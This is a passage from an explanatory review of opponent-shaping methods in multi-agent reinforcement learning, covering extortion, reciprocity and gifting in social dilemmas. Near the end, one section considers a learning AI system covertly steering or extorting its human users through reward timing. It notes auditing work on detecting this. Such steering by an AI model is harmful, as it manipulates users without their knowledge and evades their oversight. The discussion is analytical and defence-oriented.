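Memory matters most in matching pennies, where the Good Shepherd gained nothing. Khan and colleagues separately tested context, the memory Shaper carries between episodes, by clearing it after every episode. Shaper's score in matching pennies dropped from 0.5 to 0 with two-round episodes but stayed at 0.5 with 100-round episodes, because a long episode contains enough history for Shaper to work out what the co-player is doing. In another test, a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper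 switched to exploiting the co-player's frozen policy and averaged −0.8, while a version without context played as before and averaged −1.25.

The agent with almost no memory did best only in the Coin Game column. Khan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the present position often reveals past behaviour. For example, when two agents and a new coin are on the same square, both agents almost always went for the last coin, so one of them was defecting. Second, a practised agent can reach every coin before a beginner does, which leaves the beginner with no rewards to learn from. The researchers conclude that the game is a poor test of shaping. This also weakens the M-FOS result above, because a high score against a beginner could come simply from being better at collecting coins.

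"Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games" puts more weight on a game from Melting Pot in which agents move around a grid with limited vision, collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then challenge each other. The mix of tokens an agent holds determines how likely it is to cooperate in the resulting prisoner's dilemma. Shaper and its co-player each scored roughly four times as much as naive learners did against each other. Shaper picked up most of the tokens early on, especially the "defect" ones, so its co-player had mainly "cooperate" tokens left and learned that holding them raised its score. This is shaping in the full sense, but it works by limiting the co-player's options and has little in common with tit-for-tat.

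Khan and colleagues also matched the trained agents against one another, although all of them had trained only against naive learners. In the grid game, two Shapers scored about 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents about 16.3 each, while two Good Shepherds scored zero. When a Shaper played an M-FOS agent, the Shaper scored only 7.3 and the M-FOS agent 5.1.

### Weighing this game against later ones

In the grid game, M-FOS scored 15.5 when Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies but only 7.4 with PPO. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) identified a flaw in the M-FOS policy gradient, related to how co-players learn in practice, that could explain such a gap.

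A co-player trained by reinforcement learning usually plays a minibatch of $B$ games in parallel and makes one update from all of them, because a single game is too noisy. Anything a shaping agent does in one of these games therefore has only about $1/B$ of the influence on that update. But the updated co-player then plays the next round of all $B$ games, so the update affects the agent in every one of them.

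Suppose $B$ is 100 and the agent considers punishing a defection in one game. Punishing lowers its reward in that game by 1, but makes the co-player slightly more cooperative after the next update, which later earns the agent an extra 0.05 in each of the 100 games. The agent gains 5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 4, or 0.04 per game.

A correct policy gradient has to reproduce this sum. Let $G^b_{\text{now}}$ be the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$, and let $G^b_{\text{later}}$ be its reward in that game's later episodes. Meulemans and colleagues derive the gradient

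$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla\log\pi(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\Big(\tfrac1B\,G^b_{\text{now}}+\tfrac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}G^{b'}_{\text{later}}\Big)\Big]$$

where $h^b_l$ is everything the agent has observed in game $b$ up to step $l$, including earlier episodes. They call the method COALA-PG, for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. The bracket is the credit an action receives. Rewards from before the co-player's update count only for the game in which the agent acted, while rewards from after it are averaged over the whole minibatch. The rules differ as follows in the example:

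| Rule | Credit for current episode | Credit for later episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| M-FOS | −1 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| Ordinary policy gradient on each game | −0.01 | +0.0005 | −0.0095 |

M-FOS averages the later rewards but leaves out the factor $1/B$ on the current ones, so with a minibatch of 100 games it weights the current episode 100 times too heavily. The ordinary policy gradient includes later rewards only from the game where the agent acted, so it omits the benefit in the other 99. Both rules give the same ratio of present to future rewards, and the agent learns not to punish under either. The error grows with the size of the minibatch. Evolution strategies avoid it because they score a whole meta-episode at once, without assigning credit to individual actions.

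The gradient also sums the contributions from the $B$ games rather than averaging them. Each action has only a tiny effect on the co-player, so averaging would make the shaping signal vanish in large minibatches.

COALA-PG requires no derivatives of the co-player's update. Meulemans and colleagues also show that LOLA's update is a special case of their gradient, so an agent could estimate LOLA's update without the higher-order derivatives that make LOLA noisy.

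### COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup

Meulemans and colleagues trained a recurrent network that could remember many episodes. It met a mixture of naive learners and other learning-aware agents without being told which kind it was facing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it extorted naive learners and earned considerably more from them than agents trained with the other rules did. It followed the third plan in the first table above, defecting little at the start of a meta-episode and exploiting its co-player towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start, and those trained with the ordinary policy gradient did just as badly, as the credit calculation suggests they should.

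COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, but only when their group also included naive learners. Groups trained with the M-FOS rule or the ordinary gradient fell into mutual defection. M-FOS pairs had cooperated in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used exact returns and a much simpler policy.

The other test was a small version of Cleanup with two players on a 5-by-4 grid. One column is the river and another is the orchard. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears with a probability of 0.35. Each patch present lowers the chance of a new apple by a third of its maximum, so three patches stop apples from growing. Players clean a square by walking onto it and can freeze each other for five steps.

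COALA-PG agents earned more with naive co-players than agents trained with the other methods did. The naive agents learned to freeze their partner less often and to do more of the cleaning. They were still better off than naive agents paired with the other methods, because the game had less dirt and more apples. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other even less. These results come from five training runs, and the naive agents were pretrained because they would have learned too slowly from scratch. This version of Cleanup is also much smaller than the five-player version in which Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy.

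### Changing what pays for the co-player

Simulating thousands of complete courses of learning takes a lot of computation. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, used a shortcut. Their method, whose full name is Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, has no model of how a co-player learns. It assumes only what the result of that learning will look like, namely that the co-player chooses actions with higher expected returns more often:

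$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

Player 2's expected return $Q^2(s,b)$ depends on how player 1 will respond, so player 1 can change this return, and therefore player 2's predicted behaviour, by changing its own responses.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.96$, cooperation is worth $2\gamma r-1$ more to player 2 than defection. At $r=0.2$ it is worth 0.62 less, and the formula predicts that player 2 will cooperate 35 per cent of the time. At $r=1$ it is worth 0.92 more, and the prediction rises to 72 per cent. Player 1 can therefore see a benefit in reciprocating without working out any of player 2's learning steps.

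Because the predicted policy now depends on player 1's parameters, player 1's policy gradient gains a term:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary gradient. The second makes the co-player's actions more likely when they were good for player 1, by increasing the co-player's return from them. To estimate this second part, player 1 adds up the rewards the co-player received after the action it chose and works out how player 1's own later actions affected those rewards. For the actions the co-player didn't choose, player 1 uses a critic, a second network that estimates returns.

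In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The policy stayed a little short of strict tit-for-tat, partly because the formula never gives a probability of exactly 1. Aghajohari and colleagues also noticed that once both agents cooperate all the time, training contains hardly any defections to respond to, so the agents slowly become less likely to retaliate.

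In the Coin Game on a 3 by 3 grid, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against a program that always defects they averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA on the same type of processor. During training, each agent played against both copies of itself and earlier saved versions. Leaving out either kind of partner made the agents less cooperative and easier to exploit, although they still worked.

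### Aligning advantages

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies LOQA's shaping term to a product of advantages. The original term is $\gamma^tA^1_t\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)$, summed over the episode. The paper assumes that player 2 chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly player 2 favours better actions.

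If we ignore the denominator that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the logarithm of $\hat\pi^2$ is just $\beta Q^2$. The shaping term becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)\Big]$$

Player 1 affects $Q^2$ through its later actions in the episode. The policy gradient formula also gives this effect, as a sum over later steps $k$ of $A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k)$, where $A^2_k$ is player 2's advantage at step $k$. Each pair of an earlier and a later step therefore contributes the product of player 1's advantage at the earlier step and player 2's advantage at the later one.

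The last step is to regroup these products by player 1's action. Every action then receives the ordinary advantage plus one extra term:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well player 1 has done so far, and $A^2_t$ measures how good the current step is for player 2. Suppose $A^2_t=+1$, so the action helps player 2. If player 1's past sum is −0.5, the extra term is $-0.5\beta\gamma$ and discourages the helpful action. If the past sum is +0.5, the term is $+0.5\beta\gamma$ and encourages it. The signs reverse for an action that harms player 2, so a player that has done badly has a reason to retaliate.

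These happen to be the numbers that arise in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players still choose at random, so each averages −1.5, and leave out discounting. Cooperating has an ordinary advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and is worth +1 to player 2. With $\beta=2$ and one past round to look back on, the modified advantage of cooperating is:

| Last round | Player 1's past advantage | Modified advantage of cooperating |
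|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| CD | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| DC | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Player 1 learns tit-for-tat, cooperating if player 2 cooperated in the previous round and defecting otherwise. An ordinary learner would use −0.5 in all four rows and learn to always defect. After mutual cooperation, the total is positive only if the weight $\beta$ exceeds 1.

In practice the designer sets $\beta$. Duque and colleagues also changed how their implementation weights the past, using a plain sum of past advantages divided by $1+t$ because it worked better. The method can also handle continuous actions, for which LOQA's denominator becomes an integral that is too hard to compute. With more than two players, the sum of all the co-players' advantages replaces $A^2_t$.

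Duque and colleagues show that LOQA's shaping term is the same as theirs apart from one scaling factor. LOLA's can also be written as a product of advantages, under a restrictive assumption about how the co-player's policy is parameterized. They also prove that their shaping term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. For example, if each agent always plays the same action, that action's value equals the agent's average, so its advantage is zero. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term has no effect on two agents that always defect. For the term to help, the agents must still be trying both actions when training begins.

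### From two prisoners to seven harvesters

In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues gave their agents recurrent networks that could remember all 16 rounds of the game. Over ten training runs, the agents consistently learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, here with a penalty of 3 instead of 2, the agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates, and a program that always defects could not exploit them. They performed about as well as LOQA agents. Training took half an hour.

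The negotiation game offers degrees of cooperation. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, and each receives a share of the item's value to it, equal to its own bid divided by the sum of the bids or by 5, whichever is larger. Every item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. A cooperative agent bids 5 for items it values highly and 1 for the rest, and a defector bids 5 for everything. For one item of each kind, the first agent's payoff is:

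| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Defect | 4.67 | 3.00 |

The game contains a prisoner's dilemma. PPO learners bid high for everything. PPO learners trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other but also kept cooperating with defectors. Advantage Alignment agents started each game by defecting, gradually moved to cooperation with each other, and didn't give in to an agent that always defected. However, an exploited agent earns only slightly less in this game, 2.67 instead of 3, so the game is a mild test of resistance to exploitation. Training was also unstable, and the researchers selected the version of the agent that had earned the most.

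The largest test was Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest. Seven agents share six apple bushes. Each sees only an image of the area around it and can zap the others. Duque and colleagues trained five copies of the current agent alongside two earlier versions, then tested five copies alongside two unfamiliar agents that harvest greedily. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained specifically to exploit the situation gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two test scenarios, and no other algorithm averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, as the Melting Pot contest's rules allow, so a typical run may well have done worse.

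At $\beta=0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At $\beta=2$, agents rotated between bushes, left some apples on each and earned the highest total among themselves, but they did poorly among strangers because greedy ones took advantage of them. The winning policy came from $\beta=1$. Its agents each guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and harvested with moderate restraint. This resembles how Perolat and colleagues' agents defended territories in 2017 without any shaping. The method clearly helps to preserve the apples, but the territorial agents did better among strangers than the most cooperative ones.

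### What each method needs

The five methods dispense with the co-player's learning formula, but each puts something in its place.

| Method | During training | Once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Many co-players that learn from the start while it plays them | The co-player's parameters in matrix games; recordings of the last batch of episodes in the Coin Game |
| Shaper | The same | Its own observations and a memory that lasts across episodes |
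| COALA-PG | The same, plus the whole minibatch of games from which each co-player learns | Its own observations and a memory that lasts across episodes |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | The co-player's actions and rewards, and a critic fitted to those rewards | Its own observations |

The first three methods never use the co-player's rewards, but they need learners to practise on, and the designer must choose how those learners learn. The trained policies therefore contain a good deal of information about the learning rule, even though nobody wrote it into the algorithm. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, and Khan and colleagues tested Shaper mainly on new naive learners of the type it had trained with. Shaper's low scores against M-FOS suggest that an unfamiliar kind of co-player can be a serious problem.

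The evidence for LOQA and Advantage Alignment has the opposite gap. Their agents train mostly against themselves, and the researchers then tested them, with their policies fixed, against other fixed policies. The agents reciprocated in these tests, so a co-player that learns from its own rewards ought to find that cooperating with them earns it more reward. The experiments did not check whether such a co-player learns to cooperate.

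Access to the co-player's rewards is also a demanding requirement. In the original negotiation game, each agent's values are private. Duque and colleagues made them public because their method uses the co-player's values in training, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over PPO. An agent without access to its co-player's rewards would have to estimate them from behaviour before it could align its advantages with them.

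## When does shaping end in cooperation, and when in exploitation?

M-FOS learned tit-for-tat against copies of itself, but it exploited naive learners so thoroughly that those learners would have done better by always defecting. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the different outcomes must be due largely to the opponent. The case where only one player shapes the other is simpler to work out.

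### How much a shaper can take

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, player 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after a defection and $a+r$ after cooperation. Player 2 is a naive learner that cooperates with probability $q$. The slope of its average payoff in $q$ is $2r-1$, so if $r$ is above 0.5, it eventually learns to cooperate fully. Player 1 gains nothing in the long run by raising $r$ further, so it does best with $a=0$ and $r$ just above 0.5. Once $q$ reaches 1, player 1 averages $-r$, or about −0.5, and player 2 averages $2r-3$, or about −2. Two tit-for-tat players would get −1 each.

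This is extortion in the sense of Press and Dyson. With $a=0$, player 1's gain over mutual defection is $q(2-r)$ and player 2's is $q(2r-1)$. The ratio of the two does not depend on $q$, so player 1 enforces the extortion factor

$$\chi=\frac{2-r}{2r-1},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad r=\frac{\chi+2}{2\chi+1}$$

The table shows what happens at different factors when player 2 starts at $q=0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The payoffs apply once player 2 always cooperates.

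| Extortion factor | $r$ | Player 1 | Player 2 | Learning steps to full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.57 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −1.86 | 35 |
| about 75 | 0.51 | −0.51 | −1.98 | 250 |

A greedier extortioner has to wait longer for player 2 to cooperate, because player 2 learns slowly when cooperating barely increases its reward. If player 1 must keep $r$ fixed, its best choice is about 0.8 over ten episodes and about 0.6 over a hundred. A shaper that plans further ahead therefore leaves its co-player with less.

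M-FOS could push naive learners' scores below −2 because it didn't have to keep one policy. Lu and colleagues also tested it against an agent that learns a good starting policy in advance and then follows its own gradient like a naive learner. This agent's starting policies were close to tit-for-tat, and it did reasonably well against naive learners and LOLA. M-FOS still beat it, scoring −0.67 to its −1.86. Starting as a reciprocator evidently doesn't protect an agent much if it then learns naively, since a shaper can lead it away from reciprocity.

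### What happens when both players extort

Press and Dyson concluded that an extortioner's victim can do better only if it has a theory of mind, meaning some understanding of how the extortioner will respond. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which the extortioner proposes a split and the victim can refuse it by defecting.

At $r=0.6$, accepting the split raises player 2's payoff by 0.2 and player 1's by 1.4, so player 2 loses much less than player 1 if it refuses. But refusing only helps player 2 if player 1 responds by offering more, and a naive learner never tries it because its gradient always points towards accepting. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which hold out against extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation.

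Two extortioners unintentionally hold each other to the payoff of mutual defection, −2 each. At $r=0.6$ the extortion factor is 7, so each player's gain over that payoff would have to be seven times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

Unlike under constant defection, both players can now increase their returns by cooperating. At $\gamma=0.96$, cooperating increases a player's return once the co-player's reciprocity exceeds about 0.52, and here it is 0.6. An extortioner must reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a naive learner, and the same reciprocity makes it worthwhile for another extortioner. Each player's ordinary gradient therefore points towards more cooperation, even without a shaping term.

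This gradient has a drawback of its own. It raises the probability of cooperating after a defection as well as after cooperation. If it acted alone for long enough, both players could become unconditional cooperators, and defecting would pay again. Naive learners in the population push the other way, because cooperating after their defections costs the shaper reward and teaches them nothing. In the example, the two kinds of co-player have these effects:

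| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Effect of naive learners | Effect of another extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| After the co-player defects | Lowers it to 0 | Raises it |
| After the co-player cooperates | Moves it to just above 0.5 | Raises it |

With enough of both, the first probability can stay low while the second rises towards 1, and the result is close to tit-for-tat.

### Evidence for the three steps

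Meulemans and colleagues explain cooperation between learning-aware agents in a similar way. They argue that such agents extort naive learners, that two extortioners push each other towards cooperation, and that a mixed population creates both pressures at once. They tested each step in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and agents that remembered one round.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained a learning-aware agent against naive learners with random starting policies. The agent learned to extort them, even when it started out always defecting. To check that this was extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, they fitted the extortion formulas to the policies from 64 runs. The formulas fitted these policies well and random policies badly. They didn't expect an exact match, because their agents maximised reward over the whole of a learner's training, including the early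 part when the learner hardly cooperates.

Two agents that had learned to extort naive learners were then trained against each other, and both became cooperative. Each agent followed the gradient of its own return against the other's current policy, so the same pressure acted on them as in the worked example. That pressure also explains why M-FOS pairs cooperated after starting out against naive learners.

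The last experiment compared populations over 32 runs. Agents that trained against both naive and learning-aware co-players learned to cooperate with each other, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. In those groups, no agent sees a co-player learn during play, so it can't learn from experience that reciprocating would make a defector more cooperative.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested how the mixed population gets out of defection by starting agents with a 1 per cent probability of cooperating in every situation. The only change a pure defector has an incentive to make is to cooperate sometimes after a round in which it defected and its co-player cooperated, because this rewards naive learners for cooperating. The learning-aware agents soon learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other. Only their games with each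 other gave them a reason to cooperate in the opening round.

Tit-for-tat was not stable in this population either. Agents that started with it moved to a somewhat different policy that shaped naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

### Why LOLA learned to cooperate

LOLA agents learned to cooperate when trained only against each other, which seems to contradict the claim that a mixed population is needed. Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA's update already includes both pressures. A LOLA agent assumes its co-player will take a naive learning step, which gives it an incentive to shape that step. But the simulated learner starts from the real co-player's current policy, and after one small step it still behaves much like the real co-player. Since the real co-player is itself a shaper, the agent is also pushed to cooperate, as it would be with an extortioner.

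If this is right, LOLA should do worse when it looks further ahead, because many imagined steps take the learner far from the real co-player's policy. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with a later version of LOLA that can look ahead any number of steps. Pairs of agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but their rewards fell as the number of steps increased.

Agents trained with 20 look-ahead steps earned low rewards together because they were trying to extort each other, not because they had simply gone back to defecting. Meulemans and colleagues showed this by freezing one of the trained policies and pairing it with a new naive learner. The frozen policy extorted the learner into cooperating on unfair terms.

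The researchers added the missing pressure by mixing the LOLA gradient with the ordinary gradient against the co-player's actual policy, and the results improved. At 20 look-ahead steps, they gave the ordinary gradient 60 per cent of the weight. This is fairly strong evidence for their account, since it predicted both the failure and the repair. It also means that a better forecast of how a naive learner would develop can make two shapers worse off, if neither is a naive learner.

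### Learning within a game and between games

The methods described so far either separate naive learners from shapers or differentiate through an imagined learning step. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents could learn to cooperate without either. Their agents used recurrent networks that remembered all 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The memory-one players did not learn, and the agent was not told which kind of co-player it was facing.

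To do well against a random player, an agent has to infer that player's strategy from its moves and adapt during the game. This fast learning, called in-context learning, changes the network's memory and so its behaviour, while its parameters stay fixed. Between games, training changes the parameters to raise the agent's reward, which depends partly on how co-players adapt during a game. Over many games, the agent can therefore learn to shape other agents' fast learning.

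Suppose an agent's co-player returns its cooperation 60 per cent of the time. After a few dozen rounds, the agent can recognise that cooperating increases its reward and do it more often. The co-player then receives more reward too, and its next parameter update reinforces returning cooperation. Neither agent needs a model of the other's training algorithm.

Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and others with predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the course of a game, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour actions that lead to higher returns. Over ten runs, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate in the mixed pool.

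The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the random players. They also defected when the random players stayed but the agents were told who they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any random player. The extra information made the outcome worse because an agent that knows its co-player from the start doesn't need to learn during the game, so the other agent has no learning to shape.

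The researchers also built up the process in stages using predictive policy improvement. An agent that had trained only against random players adapted quickly to several fixed strategies. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within single games and over the course of training.

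Extortion did not always earn more than mutual cooperation, which yields −1 on the payoff scale used here. The extortioner trained with predictive policy improvement averaged about −1.1, though it still earned more than its victim. The actor-critic extortioner averaged about −0.75. Weis and colleagues describe its behaviour as a complex adversarial strategy, less regular than the other agent's extortion. Pairs of these actor-critic extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The final step is therefore less reliable than the results from the full mixed pool suggest.

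The fixed length of 100 rounds raises another doubt. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both should defect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent that counted the rounds might not behave that way.

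### What if the shapers are not equally able?

In the experiments where extortion turned into cooperation, both agents had the same kind of training. M-FOS and LOLA are also both shapers, but M-FOS, which plans over 100 updates, was able to exploit LOLA, which plans over one. So for shaping to end in cooperation, each agent has to be able to make exploitation unprofitable for the other. An agent that plans much less far ahead than its opponent may not be able to do this, even if it can shape.

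Unequal ability doesn't always prevent cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues report that agents trained with their own method, COALA-PG, shaped M-FOS agents into cooperating. But extortion also works by making the victim cooperate, so a co-player's cooperation doesn't show that the split is fair. Comparing the two agents' separate returns would show whether it is.

Equally able shapers can also do badly against each other. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both drive straight, each gets −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about 0.

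A single round without memory is enough to see how this can happen. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' probabilities of driving straight, so that player 1's expected payoff is

$$V^1=x-y-100xy$$

At $x=y=0.5$, player 1's naive slope is −49, so it learns to swerve. The LOLA correction adds $\eta(100+10{,}000x)$, or $5{,}100\eta$ at this point. If the assumed learning rate $\eta$ is above about 0.01, the slope becomes positive and both players learn to drive straight. The incentive to drive straight remains even when both players always do it.

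The payoffs are so large that a single learning step at this rate would take a naive co-player from driving straight half the time to almost never doing so. LOLA therefore predicts nearly complete surrender after one step. This is consistent with Meulemans and colleagues' explanation if the effect depends on how far the imagined co-player moves rather than how many steps it takes. But an agent that looks just one step ahead isn't safe in every game, and results from the prisoner's dilemma don't automatically carry over to games where a failed threat leads to a very large loss.

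### Who supplies the naive learners?

The right mix of agents is also hard to guarantee. When Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents with neural networks in mixed groups, each agent faced a naive learner in 75 per cent of its training games. In a laboratory, the designer can supply as many naive learners as needed. If independent owners choose the agents, the owner of a naive learner has a good reason to replace it, since extortion leaves it with little more than it would get from mutual defection. If every such owner does this, there are no naive learners left to give the other agents a reason to reciprocate. Agents that already cooperate might continue, but new ones training only among themselves could end up defecting.

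Weis and colleagues' method makes this easier, because random players with fixed strategies take little compute to simulate and nobody has to own them. Each developer could include them in its own training. The experiments don't show whether two agents from separate training programmes would cooperate when they met, because the learning agents in the mixed pool trained together and each adapted to how the other was changing.

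The evidence also comes mostly from one game, although Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in their small version of Cleanup. In that game's mixed groups, the naive agents started as copies of the learning-aware ones, so the two kinds of agent had the same initial skill but learned differently during play.

### Could a capable system shape people?

A similar asymmetry could arise between a capable system and its users. A system that deals with many people over a long period can learn how their behaviour changes in response to its actions, while each person sees and adapts to only their own dealings with it. Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS could one day shape recommendation systems, trading models and any other system trained on real-world data. They were writing about shaping other machines, but an agent that learns only from the results of its actions doesn't need to be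 told whether its co-player is a machine or a person.

In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate computer programs as with generous ones. Those who knew they were playing a computer may have given in because refusing an unfair split makes sense only if the other side might change its behaviour, and they may not have expected that of a program. The researchers chose the programs' strategies in advance, so the study shows that people can be vulnerable to extortion, but not that a learning system would discover how to extort them.

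Refusal by a single user also has less effect than refusal by a player in the prisoner's dilemma. If a system's policy is fixed once it is in use, refusal doesn't change it. If the system keeps learning from a very large number of people, one person's refusal has almost no effect on the next update. But people can do things a naive learner can't, such as warn each other or leave, and many of their dealings with software involve no social dilemma.

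This kind of influence is hard to detect because each reward may look harmless on its own. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues study how reinforcement-learning agents can steer human decisions by controlling when people receive rewards. They model human choices with recurrent networks of only four hidden units, which are easier to interpret than the larger networks they replace. They present their method as the first deployable way to audit reward schedules for covert steering. An auditor using it would examine the pattern of rewards over time and its effect on people's choices, which is also where extortion shows up in the prisoner's dilemma.

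## Does letting agents give each other rewards help?

An agent that shapes a co-player through play can reward it only with moves the game already offers. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gives agents a more direct tool, an extra action that passes reward to others. It defines a gift as a reward that one agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. The agents aren't told when to give, so they have to learn whether the new action is useful, using an ordinary learning algorithm.

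### Who pays for a gift?

Lupu and Precup compared three payment rules:

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Does it create reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The giver, which loses as much as it gives | No |
| Fixed budget | No agent; each has an allowance for gifts at the start of every episode | Yes, up to the size of the allowance |
| Replenishable budget | No agent; each one's allowance starts at zero and grows as it collects reward from the environment | Yes, up to a fixed fraction of what the agents collect |

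Agents cannot spend either kind of budget on themselves. Gifts they receive don't add to a replenishable budget, because agents could then keep refilling each other's budgets.

The payment rule also affects what collective return measures, because budgeted gifts add to the total whereas zero-sum gifts cancel out. Ten agents with a budget of 40 each could raise their collective return by 400 per episode without producing anything. Lupu and Precup therefore also measured sustainability, which excludes gifts and is the average time in an episode at which agents collect rewards from the environment.

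### Gifts in a commons

Their test used a version of Perolat and colleagues' commons game with ten agents, each a separate deep Q-network. Besides the beam that removes a rival, agents could now fire a gift beam with the same range, which split a reward of 1 equally among everyone it reached. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected.

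All the groups performed about equally well for the first 1,000 episodes. Agents without gifts then went through the tragedy that Perolat and colleagues had described, from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500, and both budgeted groups suffered a collapse of the same size and length. The zero-sum group had only a small dip and reached its best performance by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All the groups ended up at about the same level, so zero-sum gifts helped the agents avoid the collapse but didn't improve the final outcome.

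Generosity was probably not the main reason. These agents explore by sometimes acting at random, so they often gave gifts by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1 unit of reward if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned early to remove whoever was in front of them, partly to avoid this loss. While the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired the removal beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts. Yet they had kept more rivals out of the game earlier in training, so their aim must have been better. When apples became scarce, they had already learned to reduce the number of harvesters. A good test of this explanation would be to replace gifting with an action that carries the same penalty but rewards nobody, which should have much the same effect.

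Lupu and Precup also tested policies saved at different points in training, with both beams disabled. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000, zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone, but they later became just as greedy. Lupu and Precup believe the agents had been using gifts to encourage restraint. They base this on gifting levelling off during the same period, which is weaker evidence than a finding that restrained agents received more gifts.

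Gifting itself faded under all three rules. Agents with budgets still occasionally chose the gifting action, but only to do nothing once their budget had run out. An agent does best by accepting gifts and giving none, and here the agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't withhold gifts from those that never gave. Learning to give is also hard for an ordinary algorithm because the giver loses out immediately and benefits only after the receiver has changed its behaviour.

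### Gifts in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, agents don't need to keep giving. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium, so gifts only have to help the agents reach it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a single-round version with these payoffs:

| | Co-player hunts | Co-player forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | $r$, 1 |
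| Forage | 1, $r$ | 1, 1 |

These match Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs, where $r$, the payoff for hunting alone, determines how risky hunting is. Wang and colleagues set $r$ to −2, −6 and −10. By the earlier formula, hunting is the better reply only if the co-player hunts with a probability above 75, 87.5 and about 92 per cent respectively.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to that equilibrium. Suppose $r=-6$ and both agents start with the same probability of hunting. Both learn to hunt if that probability is above 87.5 per cent, and to forage if it is below. The basin of the prosocial equilibrium, where both hunt, is therefore small, and it shrinks as the risk grows.

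Wang and colleagues then let each agent combine its move with a zero-sum gift of 10. The row player's payoffs at $r=-6$ become:

| | Hunt | Forage | Hunt and give | Forage and give |
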